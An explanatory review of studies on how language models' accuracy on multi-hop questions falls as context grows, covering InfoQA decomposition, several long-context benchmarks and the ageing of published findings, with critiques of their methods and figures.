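The best reply to these objections is that β describes a particular model rather than an ideal reader. After 10,000 tokens of similar names, Qwen3-14B may be uncertain of an answer that the text settles. If β stands for that remaining uncertainty, it can be above zero, and it would plausibly grow with length, distractors and hops. It could also differ between an 8-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model, as the fitted values do.

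This is a reasonable way to think about difficulty, but it no longer implies the ceiling. Step 1 assumed that the output can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, which isn't true for a limited reader, at least with capacity defined as in the appendix. A chain of thought written at temperature zero has no entropy given its input, but writing down "Ilse Marrow" can still make the town much easier to find. The explanation is also circular if a low score is the only evidence of a high demand.

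A better approach is to look for the answer inside the model. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) did this with a simple lookup task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. The input assigned a value to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with filler after each. The model then had to give the first key's value in a single token. The researchers distinguish the information about the answer that is available in the model's internal state from the information its output uses, and apply a Fano bound to the latter.

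When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value with 256 tokens of filler, as it often did, a simple classifier trained on the model's final internal state recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The last layer therefore usually still contained the answer. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model answered correctly in none of 400 trials. When the researchers restated the correct assignment at intervals of 128 tokens near the question, it answered correctly in 399.

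The answer was always one token long, so the output's capacity can't have caused the failures or the recovery. The information was lost between the evidence and the output, which is also where the reply would have to place the loss. But the models had 2 to 3 billion parameters and the task required a single lookup, and Karim and colleagues don't claim that the same mechanism explains failures on questions about documents.

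### InfoQA: one hop per call

If one output can't carry a whole chain of reasoning, several outputs might. Wan and colleagues built a method called InfoQA on this idea. It works through a question as follows:

1. The model receives the context and a question about the first hop only, such as "Who built the Tarrow Bridge?"
2. The method discards the model's reasoning and keeps the answer, Brask Engineering.
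3. It rewrites the original question around that answer: "In which town did the founder of Brask Engineering grow up?"
4. The cycle repeats until no hops remain.

Each call still has to search the full text. The question gets shorter along the way, and no call has to read the reasoning from earlier ones. Wan and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. One kept the old reasoning in the prompt (no pruning), and the other had the model do the whole chain in one pass (no decomposition). Qwen3-14B scored as follows:

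| Questions | Chain-of-thought | InfoQA | No pruning | No decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hops, all lengths | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 4 hops, 2,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 hops, 4,000 tokens | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4 hops, 8,000 tokens | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 hops, 10,000 tokens | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

In the middle of the range, InfoQA almost doubles the four-hop score at 4,000 tokens and quadruples it at 8,000. Making more calls alone doesn't explain this gain, since Self-Consistency also makes five calls, each attempting the full chain, and averaged only 0.75.

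InfoQA delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Its four-hop score falls from 0.69 at 8,000 tokens to 0.30 at 10,000. According to the fitted formula, one-hop questions stay within capacity up to 13,200 tokens, so every call should have been within capacity. If each of the four calls succeeded as often as InfoQA did on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens (0.96), the four-hop score would be about 0.85.

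Wan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to rewriting, which can drop a condition such as a date and lead the chain to a plausible but wrong name. They also cite the model's limited ability to handle very long texts, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with a limit on the output.

With InfoQA, the four-hop score of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, dropped from 0.67 at 8,000 tokens to 0.12 at 10,000, a sharper fall than with any of the single-pass prompts. At 8,000 tokens, it scored only 0.28 on three-hop questions, much lower than on four-hop ones. If each hop added difficulty, the three-hop score would be the higher of the two, so something particular to the questions or to the rewriting must be involved.

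#### A problem with the ablations

Comparing the method with and without decomposition doesn't reliably show how much decomposition contributes. A one-hop question has nothing to decompose, so removing that step should not change its score. But at 10,000 tokens, the one-hop score was 0.96 with decomposition and 0.28 without it, while direct prompting scored 0.91. The version without decomposition must differ in some other way, perhaps in how its prompt asks for the answer.

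The code published by KaiyangWan lists the script for this row as "without decomposition", but the row is wrongly described in the appendix as a test without distractors. Its fitted γ of 1.05 is then used there as evidence that distracting text makes errors compound, although 1.05 is the lowest value that the search allowed.

The version without pruning is easier to interpret. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.78 and the four-hop score at 4,000 tokens from 0.93 to 0.69. A few sentences of reasoning add little to a 4,000-token input, so the extra length is unlikely to explain the drop. Those sentences mention names that are no longer needed for the next step, which may act as similar distractors. They may also lead the model to return to an earlier step.

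### Other explanations for InfoQA's gain

The gain from splitting a question fits the capacity account, but most of its rivals predict it too.

If the model struggles to find the facts, InfoQA helps because each new question names what to look for. "Who founded Brask Engineering?" contains a name that also appears in the sentence that answers it, while the original question mentions only the bridge. Zhang and colleagues also raised accuracy in a single call by telling the model which documents to use. InfoQA helps for a different reason if the model struggles to combine the facts, because no call has to combine any. InfoQA should also help under the attention account of distractors, since naming the company in the question should raise the evidence sentence's score above the distractors' scores.

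Starting each step without the earlier text would also reduce the kind of error accumulation that Hou and colleagues describe. In the lookup task that Karim and colleagues used, restating a fact near the question restored accuracy, and InfoQA similarly restates each intermediate answer in the next question.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether separate calls matter. Nine models answered 1,433 multi-hop questions from memory, with no text supplied. In one condition, the model answered all the sub-questions in a single call. In another, each sub-question had its own call, with the earlier answers filled in. The researchers had checked every set of sub-questions by hand, so badly chosen sub-questions could not cause an error.

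For the six smaller models (7 to 72 billion parameters), sub-questions in a single call raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across the six datasets, and separate calls raised it by 10. The benefit evidently came from spelling out the steps, because spreading them over several outputs added nothing. For GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, the single call made almost no difference and separate calls lowered accuracy by about 3 points. These questions came with no context, so the results can't show whether separate calls become useful at 10,000 tokens. The single-call prompt also included worked examples, which may have raised its accuracy.

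The same comparison would be easy to run on the four-hop inputs at 10,000 tokens. One run would give Qwen3-14B all four sub-questions in a single call, and another would give it one sub-question per call. If the limit is on how much information one output can carry, the single call should still collapse and the separate calls should do much better. Similar scores in both runs would suggest instead that the sub-questions help by making each fact easier to find. A third run could use separate calls with the correct earlier answers filled in, which would show how much of InfoQA's fall to 0.30 comes from passing on a wrong name.

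## Where accuracy falls in other tests and in newer models

Wan and colleagues measured the four-hop collapse in two Qwen3 models, using one set of invented names and one rule for adding distractors. In other studies, from 2025 and 2026, accuracy falls most steeply before 512 tokens in one case and near 60,000 in another, and one recent model shows no clear loss between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies also differ in their questions, filler and scoring. To judge whether a result applies to another model or task, a reader has to work out which of these differences changed where accuracy falls.

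### A drop below 2,000 tokens

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from SQuAD, where one passage is enough to answer each question. For each question, they kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and lengthened the input by adding pieces of other questions' passages before that window, excluding any piece that contained the answer. The table gives exact-match scores.

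| Input length (tokens) | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | SQuAD, GPT-4.1 | SQuAD, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.575 | 0.505 | 0.635 | 0.545 |
| 512 | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.590 | 0.545 |
| 1,024 | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.595 | 0.555 |
| 2,048 | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.570 | 0.520 |

Dhara and Sheth conclude that irrelevant text reduces accuracy more on multi-hop questions. Their abstract puts the loss on HotpotQA at nearly twice the loss on SQuAD, but in the table it is about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and ten times as large for GPT-4.1-mini.

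Most of the HotpotQA questions probably lacked half their evidence. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, and a 256-token window holds about three of them. If the paragraphs are in random order, the other evidence paragraph has only a two-in-nine chance of falling in the same window as the answer. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because the answer usually doesn't appear in the text and the method then takes the earliest window.

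The answer-type shortcut can explain why accuracy falls with length, but missing evidence alone can't, since it is missing at every length. A 256-token window that has to contain the answer may include only one or two names of the right type, so a model can often pick the right one without the other fact. As the context grows, pieces of other passages add more names, and the model's guess gets worse. On SQuAD, the window normally contains everything the question needs, so extra names do less harm. The HotpotQA curve may therefore largely measure how quickly this shortcut stops working. Keeping both evidence paragraphs whole at every length would show whether it does.

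Dhara and Sheth also offer a rough formula for the loss. They assume that the share of attention on the evidence equals its share of the tokens, and that each of *k* hops multiplies the effect:

success at length L ∝ (256 / L)^k

Between 256 and 2,048 tokens, the evidence's share falls to one eighth of its starting value. The formula therefore predicts that models keep one eighth of their starting accuracy on one-hop questions and one sixty-fourth on two-hop questions. GPT-4.1 kept 90% on SQuAD (one-hop) and 53% on HotpotQA (two-hop). The formula correctly predicts a larger loss on two-hop questions but greatly overestimates both losses, presumably because trained models don't spread their attention evenly.

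### A cliff at half of the context window

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report a much later cliff for Qwen2.5-7B, at 40% to 50% of its 128K window, or roughly 52,000 to 66,000 tokens. Average F1 falls there from 0.56 to 0.30 and stays near 0.28 in longer inputs. They define a cliff as a drop of more than 30% after which scores stay below half of their earlier level. The later scores average 49% of the earlier ones, so this result barely meets the definition, and the scores remain well above the near-zero scores of the four-hop collapse.

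Wang and colleagues did not pad or cut any texts, and they argue that this gives stronger evidence that length is the cause. Their method avoids the side effects of padding, but the texts and questions differ from one length to another. The short inputs are 500 passages from SQuAD, and the long ones are 500 texts from NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about whole books and film scripts.

The change of dataset can't have directly caused the sharp drop in accuracy, because the NarrativeQA texts start at 20% of the context window and the drop comes well after that. A change in the mix of texts within NarrativeQA could have caused it. Film scripts are usually shorter than novels, so novels probably make up more of the longer texts, and questions about long novels may be harder for reasons other than length.

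The short end of the curve is also unclear. The SQuAD passages average 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the context window, yet the paper places them at 5% to 10% of it. If the average is right, the experiment has few or no inputs near 10,000 tokens, so its "stable region" doesn't show what happens to accuracy at that length.

Five detection methods agree closely on where accuracy collapses, but four of them share a filter that accepts peaks only between 30% and 60% of the window. Those four could not have found a threshold at 10% or 80%, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The paper also derives a threshold of 49% from the position encoding RoPE, by calculating how many tokens one of its rotations takes to repeat. But RoPE uses many rotation speeds at once, so distant positions don't become indistinguishable when one rotation repeats.

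Results from the same model on another task are evidence against a fixed threshold. Qwen2.5-7B lost just 7.5 points on HotpotQA between 8K and 128K tokens in tests by Gao and colleagues that used only repeated sentences as filler. A threshold such as "40–50%" of the window therefore describes one mix of texts and questions rather than the model's usable length, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a model with a larger window.

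### One to four hops in novels

In *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of hops and the context length. They took excerpts of 64K, 96K and 128K tokens from 83 public-domain novels and had GPT-4o write questions that combine one to four paragraphs. Seven models answered with chain-of-thought, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent.

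| Hops | Evidence only | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 |

Most of the four-hop loss happens before 64K tokens. Accuracy at 64K is about 19 points below the evidence-only score, and doubling the length lowers it by only another 5. The real gap at 64K is probably wider than 19 points, because Gupta and colleagues ran the long inputs only on questions that all seven models had answered correctly from the evidence alone. They tested no lengths between the evidence-only input and 64K, so the loss could begin at 5,000 tokens or at 50,000.

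On this test, extra length lowers one-hop and four-hop accuracy about equally. The gap between them is 12.6 points at 64K tokens and 12.8 at 128K. For Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought, the same gap grew from 2 points at 500 tokens to 87 at 10,000. Raising the one-hop score to the fourth power gives an estimated four-hop accuracy of 56% at 64K and 45% at 128K, well below the measured 74% and 69%. On the invented chains, the same calculation gave estimates far above the measured accuracy.

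The way Gupta and colleagues built their questions probably explains much of this. Every paragraph behind a question contains the same central keyword, such as a main character's name. A model can search for that name and find several of the paragraphs without first working out an intermediate answer. In the Tarrow Bridge question, by contrast, only the name Ilse Marrow leads to the sentence about Port Kelby. Ten student annotators judged that about 95% of the novel questions needed the stated number of reasoning steps, but a question can need four paragraphs without requiring the model to find them in sequence.

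The best models lost less accuracy, but every model lost some. OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.5% on one-hop questions at 64K tokens to 78.8% on four-hop questions at 128K, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 92.3% to 78.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which scored lowest on the hardest questions, fell from 82.5% to 57.4%.

### Reasoning tasks in seven languages

In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) tested a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but at eight input sizes, from no distractors to 128K tokens. Their benchmark, MLRBench, consists of short invented stories about people who move around and carry objects. Some of its seven tasks require finding one stated fact, and others require chaining facts, counting, or recognizing that the story doesn't give enough information to answer. The sentences of each story stay in their original order, and an output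 counts as correct if it contains the expected answer.

The scores below are averages over all tasks and seven languages. In the last row, a search model first picked the 100 most relevant pieces of text.

| Prompt | No distractors | 2K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.513 | 0.406 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.311 | 0.317 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.598 | 0.481 | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
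| Search, then chain-of-thought | – | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.439 | 0.416 | 0.414 |

In the chain-of-thought row, accuracy falls by 0.12 when distractors are first added, barely changes between 2K and 16K tokens, then falls by another 0.20 up to 128K. There is no collapse near 10,000 tokens. The early drop seems to come from the content of the added text rather than its length, since the original stories could already be up to 2K tokens long.

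Chain-of-thought scores lower than direct prompting at 64K and 128K tokens, but higher at every shorter length. Searching first removes nearly all of the loss at long lengths, so written reasoning evidently still works when the input is short. Hengle and colleagues write that chain-of-thought accuracy drops by 95.53% between 2K and 128K, but their table lists a 47% drop, which matches the scores.

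Accuracy also fell faster on chained facts than on single facts, particularly in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. An average over all seven tasks hides that difference, so the results for each task are more useful to a reader interested in multi-hop questions.

A leaderboard that uses only one context length can't show where accuracy drops. For HELM Long Context, from September 2025, Mai and Attia tested ten models on 100 questions from each of five tasks, all with the length limit set at 128K tokens. The tasks include HotpotQA and SQuAD from RULER, so the results can show whether a model does worse on multi-hop than on single-hop questions at that setting, but not whether it already did worse at 4K. With 100 questions per task, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

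### Long citation paths in models from 2026

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight recent models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on much longer chains. Each input describes a few hundred scientific papers and lists the citations among them. The model has to say whether a path of citations connects two papers, choose which one of four papers a path reaches, or count all the papers within reach. The papers date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ended, so memory helps little.

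For two of the models, they varied the length while drawing the other features at random:

| Model | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 | 922,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38–44% at all three lengths | | |

Neither change is statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real decline. With at most 100 questions per length, Gemini's 11-point drop has a margin of error of at least 13 points, so the true loss could be zero or more than 20 points. Luna's flat accuracy doesn't prove robustness either, because it got no counting question right at any path length or graph size. Those questions were roughly a third of its total, and its accuracy on them could not fall.

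The number of steps had a much clearer effect. With the input held at 200,000 tokens, Tran and Saparov varied the path from 3 to 31 citation links. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83% to 87% on paths of up to 15 links and 59% on paths of 31. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at 7 links to 54% at 31. Luna and the three Qwen3.5 models fell earlier, from 63–66% at 3 links to 39–48% at 7. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, lengthening the path from 15 to 31 links lowered accuracy more than making the input 4.6 times as long.

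The type of filler made no reliable difference, even when it consisted of more citation networks resembling the real one. This may not contradict the large effect of similar distractors on HotpotQA, because every question in this test already included at least one competing network, whatever the filler. If the first similar distractors cause most of the accuracy loss, as Gao and colleagues found, adding more would change little.

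#### The effect of offering a negative answer

Many of the errors occurred because a model stopped searching too early. Luna answered "no" to 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions, although the path existed for half of them. Tran and Saparov also added a fifth, always incorrect option to the multiple-choice questions, saying that no path reached any of the papers. Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model's fell from 72% to 15%. Both wrote about half as much as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

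The two versions of the input differed only by a line allowing "unanswerable" as a reply, and adding it moved two of the three models from well above chance to below it. A study that allows this reply can therefore produce a very different curve from one that doesn't. Raising reasoning effort helped less than removing the option would have. Luna rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, with eight times as many output tokens, and the other two models showed no reliable gain.

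### When every sentence changes the answer

Citation paths run through text that is mostly irrelevant. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests inputs with almost no irrelevant text. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives the model a sequence of up to 64,000 updates to a set of variables and asks for their final values. It has four levels:

- The program sets a variable once and never changes it.
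- The program can overwrite a variable with a new value.
- The program can change a variable using its own current value, as in "add 5 to x".
- The program can swap the values of two variables.

A single update determines each final value at the two easier levels, so the task is essentially a lookup, while the answer at the two harder levels can depend on a long run of earlier updates. The researchers derive all four versions from the same sequence, with the same number of variables and the updates in the same positions. Differences between levels at a given number of updates therefore come mainly from how many steps affect the answer and how hard each step is.

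Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These models can evidently find the latest value of a variable in a long input, but they fail when they have to track a value through a long series of changes.

The lower end of that range matches the longest input in the four-hop experiment, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. A StateBench sequence gets longer because it has more updates, so its 10,000 tokens may contain hundreds of dependent steps, while the Qwen3 inputs had four. StateBench therefore doesn't measure whether Claude Opus 5.5 can join four facts in 10,000 tokens.

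StateBench also shows how much wording affects accuracy. It presents every sequence in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet cells and painted cubes. Small open models scored near the maximum on write-once variables in a format borrowed from RULER, but near chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet cells. Even models with 7 billion parameters handled longer inputs in the RULER format.

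*LEAPS* (2026) supports the same conclusion. This benchmark compares thirty models at 8K to 512K tokens on six datasets for tracking changes and six for learning patterns. Even the strongest models did much worse on these tasks than on recalling facts, so a good recall score at 512K tokens is weak evidence that a model can handle dependent steps at that length.

### Comparing the location of the drop

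| Study and date | Model | Task | Filler | Lengths in tokens | Metric | Where accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-14B | Four hops, invented names | Similar distractors and padding | 500–10,000 | F1 | From 0.95 at 1,000 to 0.17 at 8,000 |
| Dhara and Sheth, March 2026 | GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA, probably with evidence missing | Pieces of other questions' passages | 256–2,048 | Exact match | Mostly between 256 and 512 |
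| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD passages, then books and scripts | None added | About 1,000–125,000 | F1 | Between 52,000 and 66,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2025 | Average of seven models | Four hops in novels | The rest of the excerpt | 64K–128K | Judge model | Mostly before 64K |
| Hengle and colleagues, March 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | Seven tasks in seven languages | Distractor passages | Up to 128K | Containment | With the first distractors, then after 16K |
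| Tran and Saparov, October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Citation paths of 3 to 31 links | Mostly unrelated text | 200,000–922,000 | Accuracy | No significant drop |
| StateBench, November 2026 | Four models from 2026 | Long series of updates | None | Up to 64,000 updates | Accuracy | Between 10,000 and 64,000 at the harder levels |

The context length at which accuracy drops isn't related in any simple way to the model's age or size. GPT-4.1 loses accuracy earlier than the much smaller Qwen3-14B, likely because of the missing evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash shows no clear loss up to 922,000 tokens in one row but falls to chance before 64,000 in another, where the task is completely different.

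Whether a task's steps depend on each other is a better guide to how much accuracy falls. Losses are steep where each step needs the result of the previous one and the text contains many passages that could mislead the model. They are milder in the novels, where a shared keyword leads to the evidence. To judge whether a model can trace a claim through 40 pages of reports, for example, a row whose task has a similar chain of steps and similar competing text is a better starting point than a row for a newer model tested on simple recall.

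The metric affects the height of an accuracy curve more than where the curve falls. Dhara and Sheth used exact match, and GPT-4.1's score of 0.635 on short SQuAD inputs is low enough to suggest that many correct answers were marked wrong only because of their wording. But if the wording changed with context length, exact-match scoring could also account for some of the decline.

### How quickly findings go out of date

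Even a result from a well-matched test may no longer hold for newer models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models' release dates and divided the trend's value for September 2026 by the original effect. A relative effect of 1 means the finding is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means the effect is gone. They call a finding expired at 0.2 or below. For example, a loss of 20 points in the original paper would count as expired if the trend put it at 4 points or less.

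By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger. The expired findings include the "lost in the middle" effect of 2023.

Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while the effect of position stays strong in individual models. Zhang and colleagues found clear position effects in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and many people still use models of that size. The verdict is mostly a reason for testers to check for the effect in a new large model rather than assume it.

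#### Which two-hop finding weakened

Queen and Zou also list a finding about two-hop questions as weakened. The finding probably concerns how models recall facts learned in training rather than how they handle long inputs, since they mention it next to the reversal curse, the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to conclude that "B is A". The most likely candidate is the difficulty models have in joining two facts without writing out any reasoning, which Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) investigated in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

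Newer models are generally, though not always, better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

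The prompts in that test contain no text to search. Better scores there suggest that newer models might do better than Qwen3-14B with direct prompting, where the model also doesn't write out the intermediate answers. The scores are not very relevant to the chain-of-thought collapse, since Qwen3-14B could already combine four facts almost perfectly at 500 tokens.

#### Old models in new papers

Recent publications can report results for old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 publications that compare language models and finds that the models had a median age of 474 days when the results appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old. Similarly, the Hengle study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026 and tested a Llama model from 2024. Wan and colleagues published their results for Qwen3 when it was only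 months old, but as of December 2026 it is about 19 months old.

Two studies can also disagree only because their samples are small. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) repeated experiments on document order and context size with current models and found that results varied greatly with the choice of question topics. A small set of topics could hide or exaggerate an effect of order. The effects of order and context size also depended strongly on the model and on how well the search engine had chosen the documents, so results from tests where the evidence was guaranteed to be in the context did not always hold for real search systems.

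### Checking a current model

The long-context scores that developers report often come from tests that don't require a model to chain facts together. Mai and Attia listed such scores in 2025. For Gemini 2.0 Flash they listed MRCR, in which a user makes the same request several times in a long conversation and the model must then reproduce one of the responses, such as the second of several poems about tapirs. This tests whether the model can tell similar passages apart, but it doesn't require using one answer to find the next. They found no developer-reported long-context score for Amazon's Nova Premier, which accepts a million tokens.

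GraphWalks comes closer to multi-hop questions, because the model has to follow connections through a long list of links. *Trace as State* (2026) tests Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and GLM-5.2 on both GraphWalks and a newer version of MRCR. Whether a developer's headline figure can be compared with the collapse on four-hop questions depends on which kind of test produced it.

None of the studies described here reran the four-hop test on a current model, so how such a model would score at 10,000 tokens is unknown. A first check would take only 600 calls to the new model, one for each of the 300 four-hop questions at 500 tokens and again at 10,000. Running Qwen3-14B alongside it would show whether the setup still gives that model scores near 0.98 at 500 tokens and 0.09 at 10,000. Without that control, a high score for the new model could be due to a change in the prompt or the scoring.

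If the new model scores near the maximum at 10,000 tokens, the tester can keep doubling the length until accuracy falls, adding similar distractors by the original rule. The longer runs should also include the two-hop and three-hop questions. If each extra hop still roughly halves the length at which accuracy starts to fall, but the falls now begin at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, the new model has the same weakness as older models at greater lengths. If accuracy starts to fall at the same length for two, three and four hops, something other than the number of hops is setting the limit.
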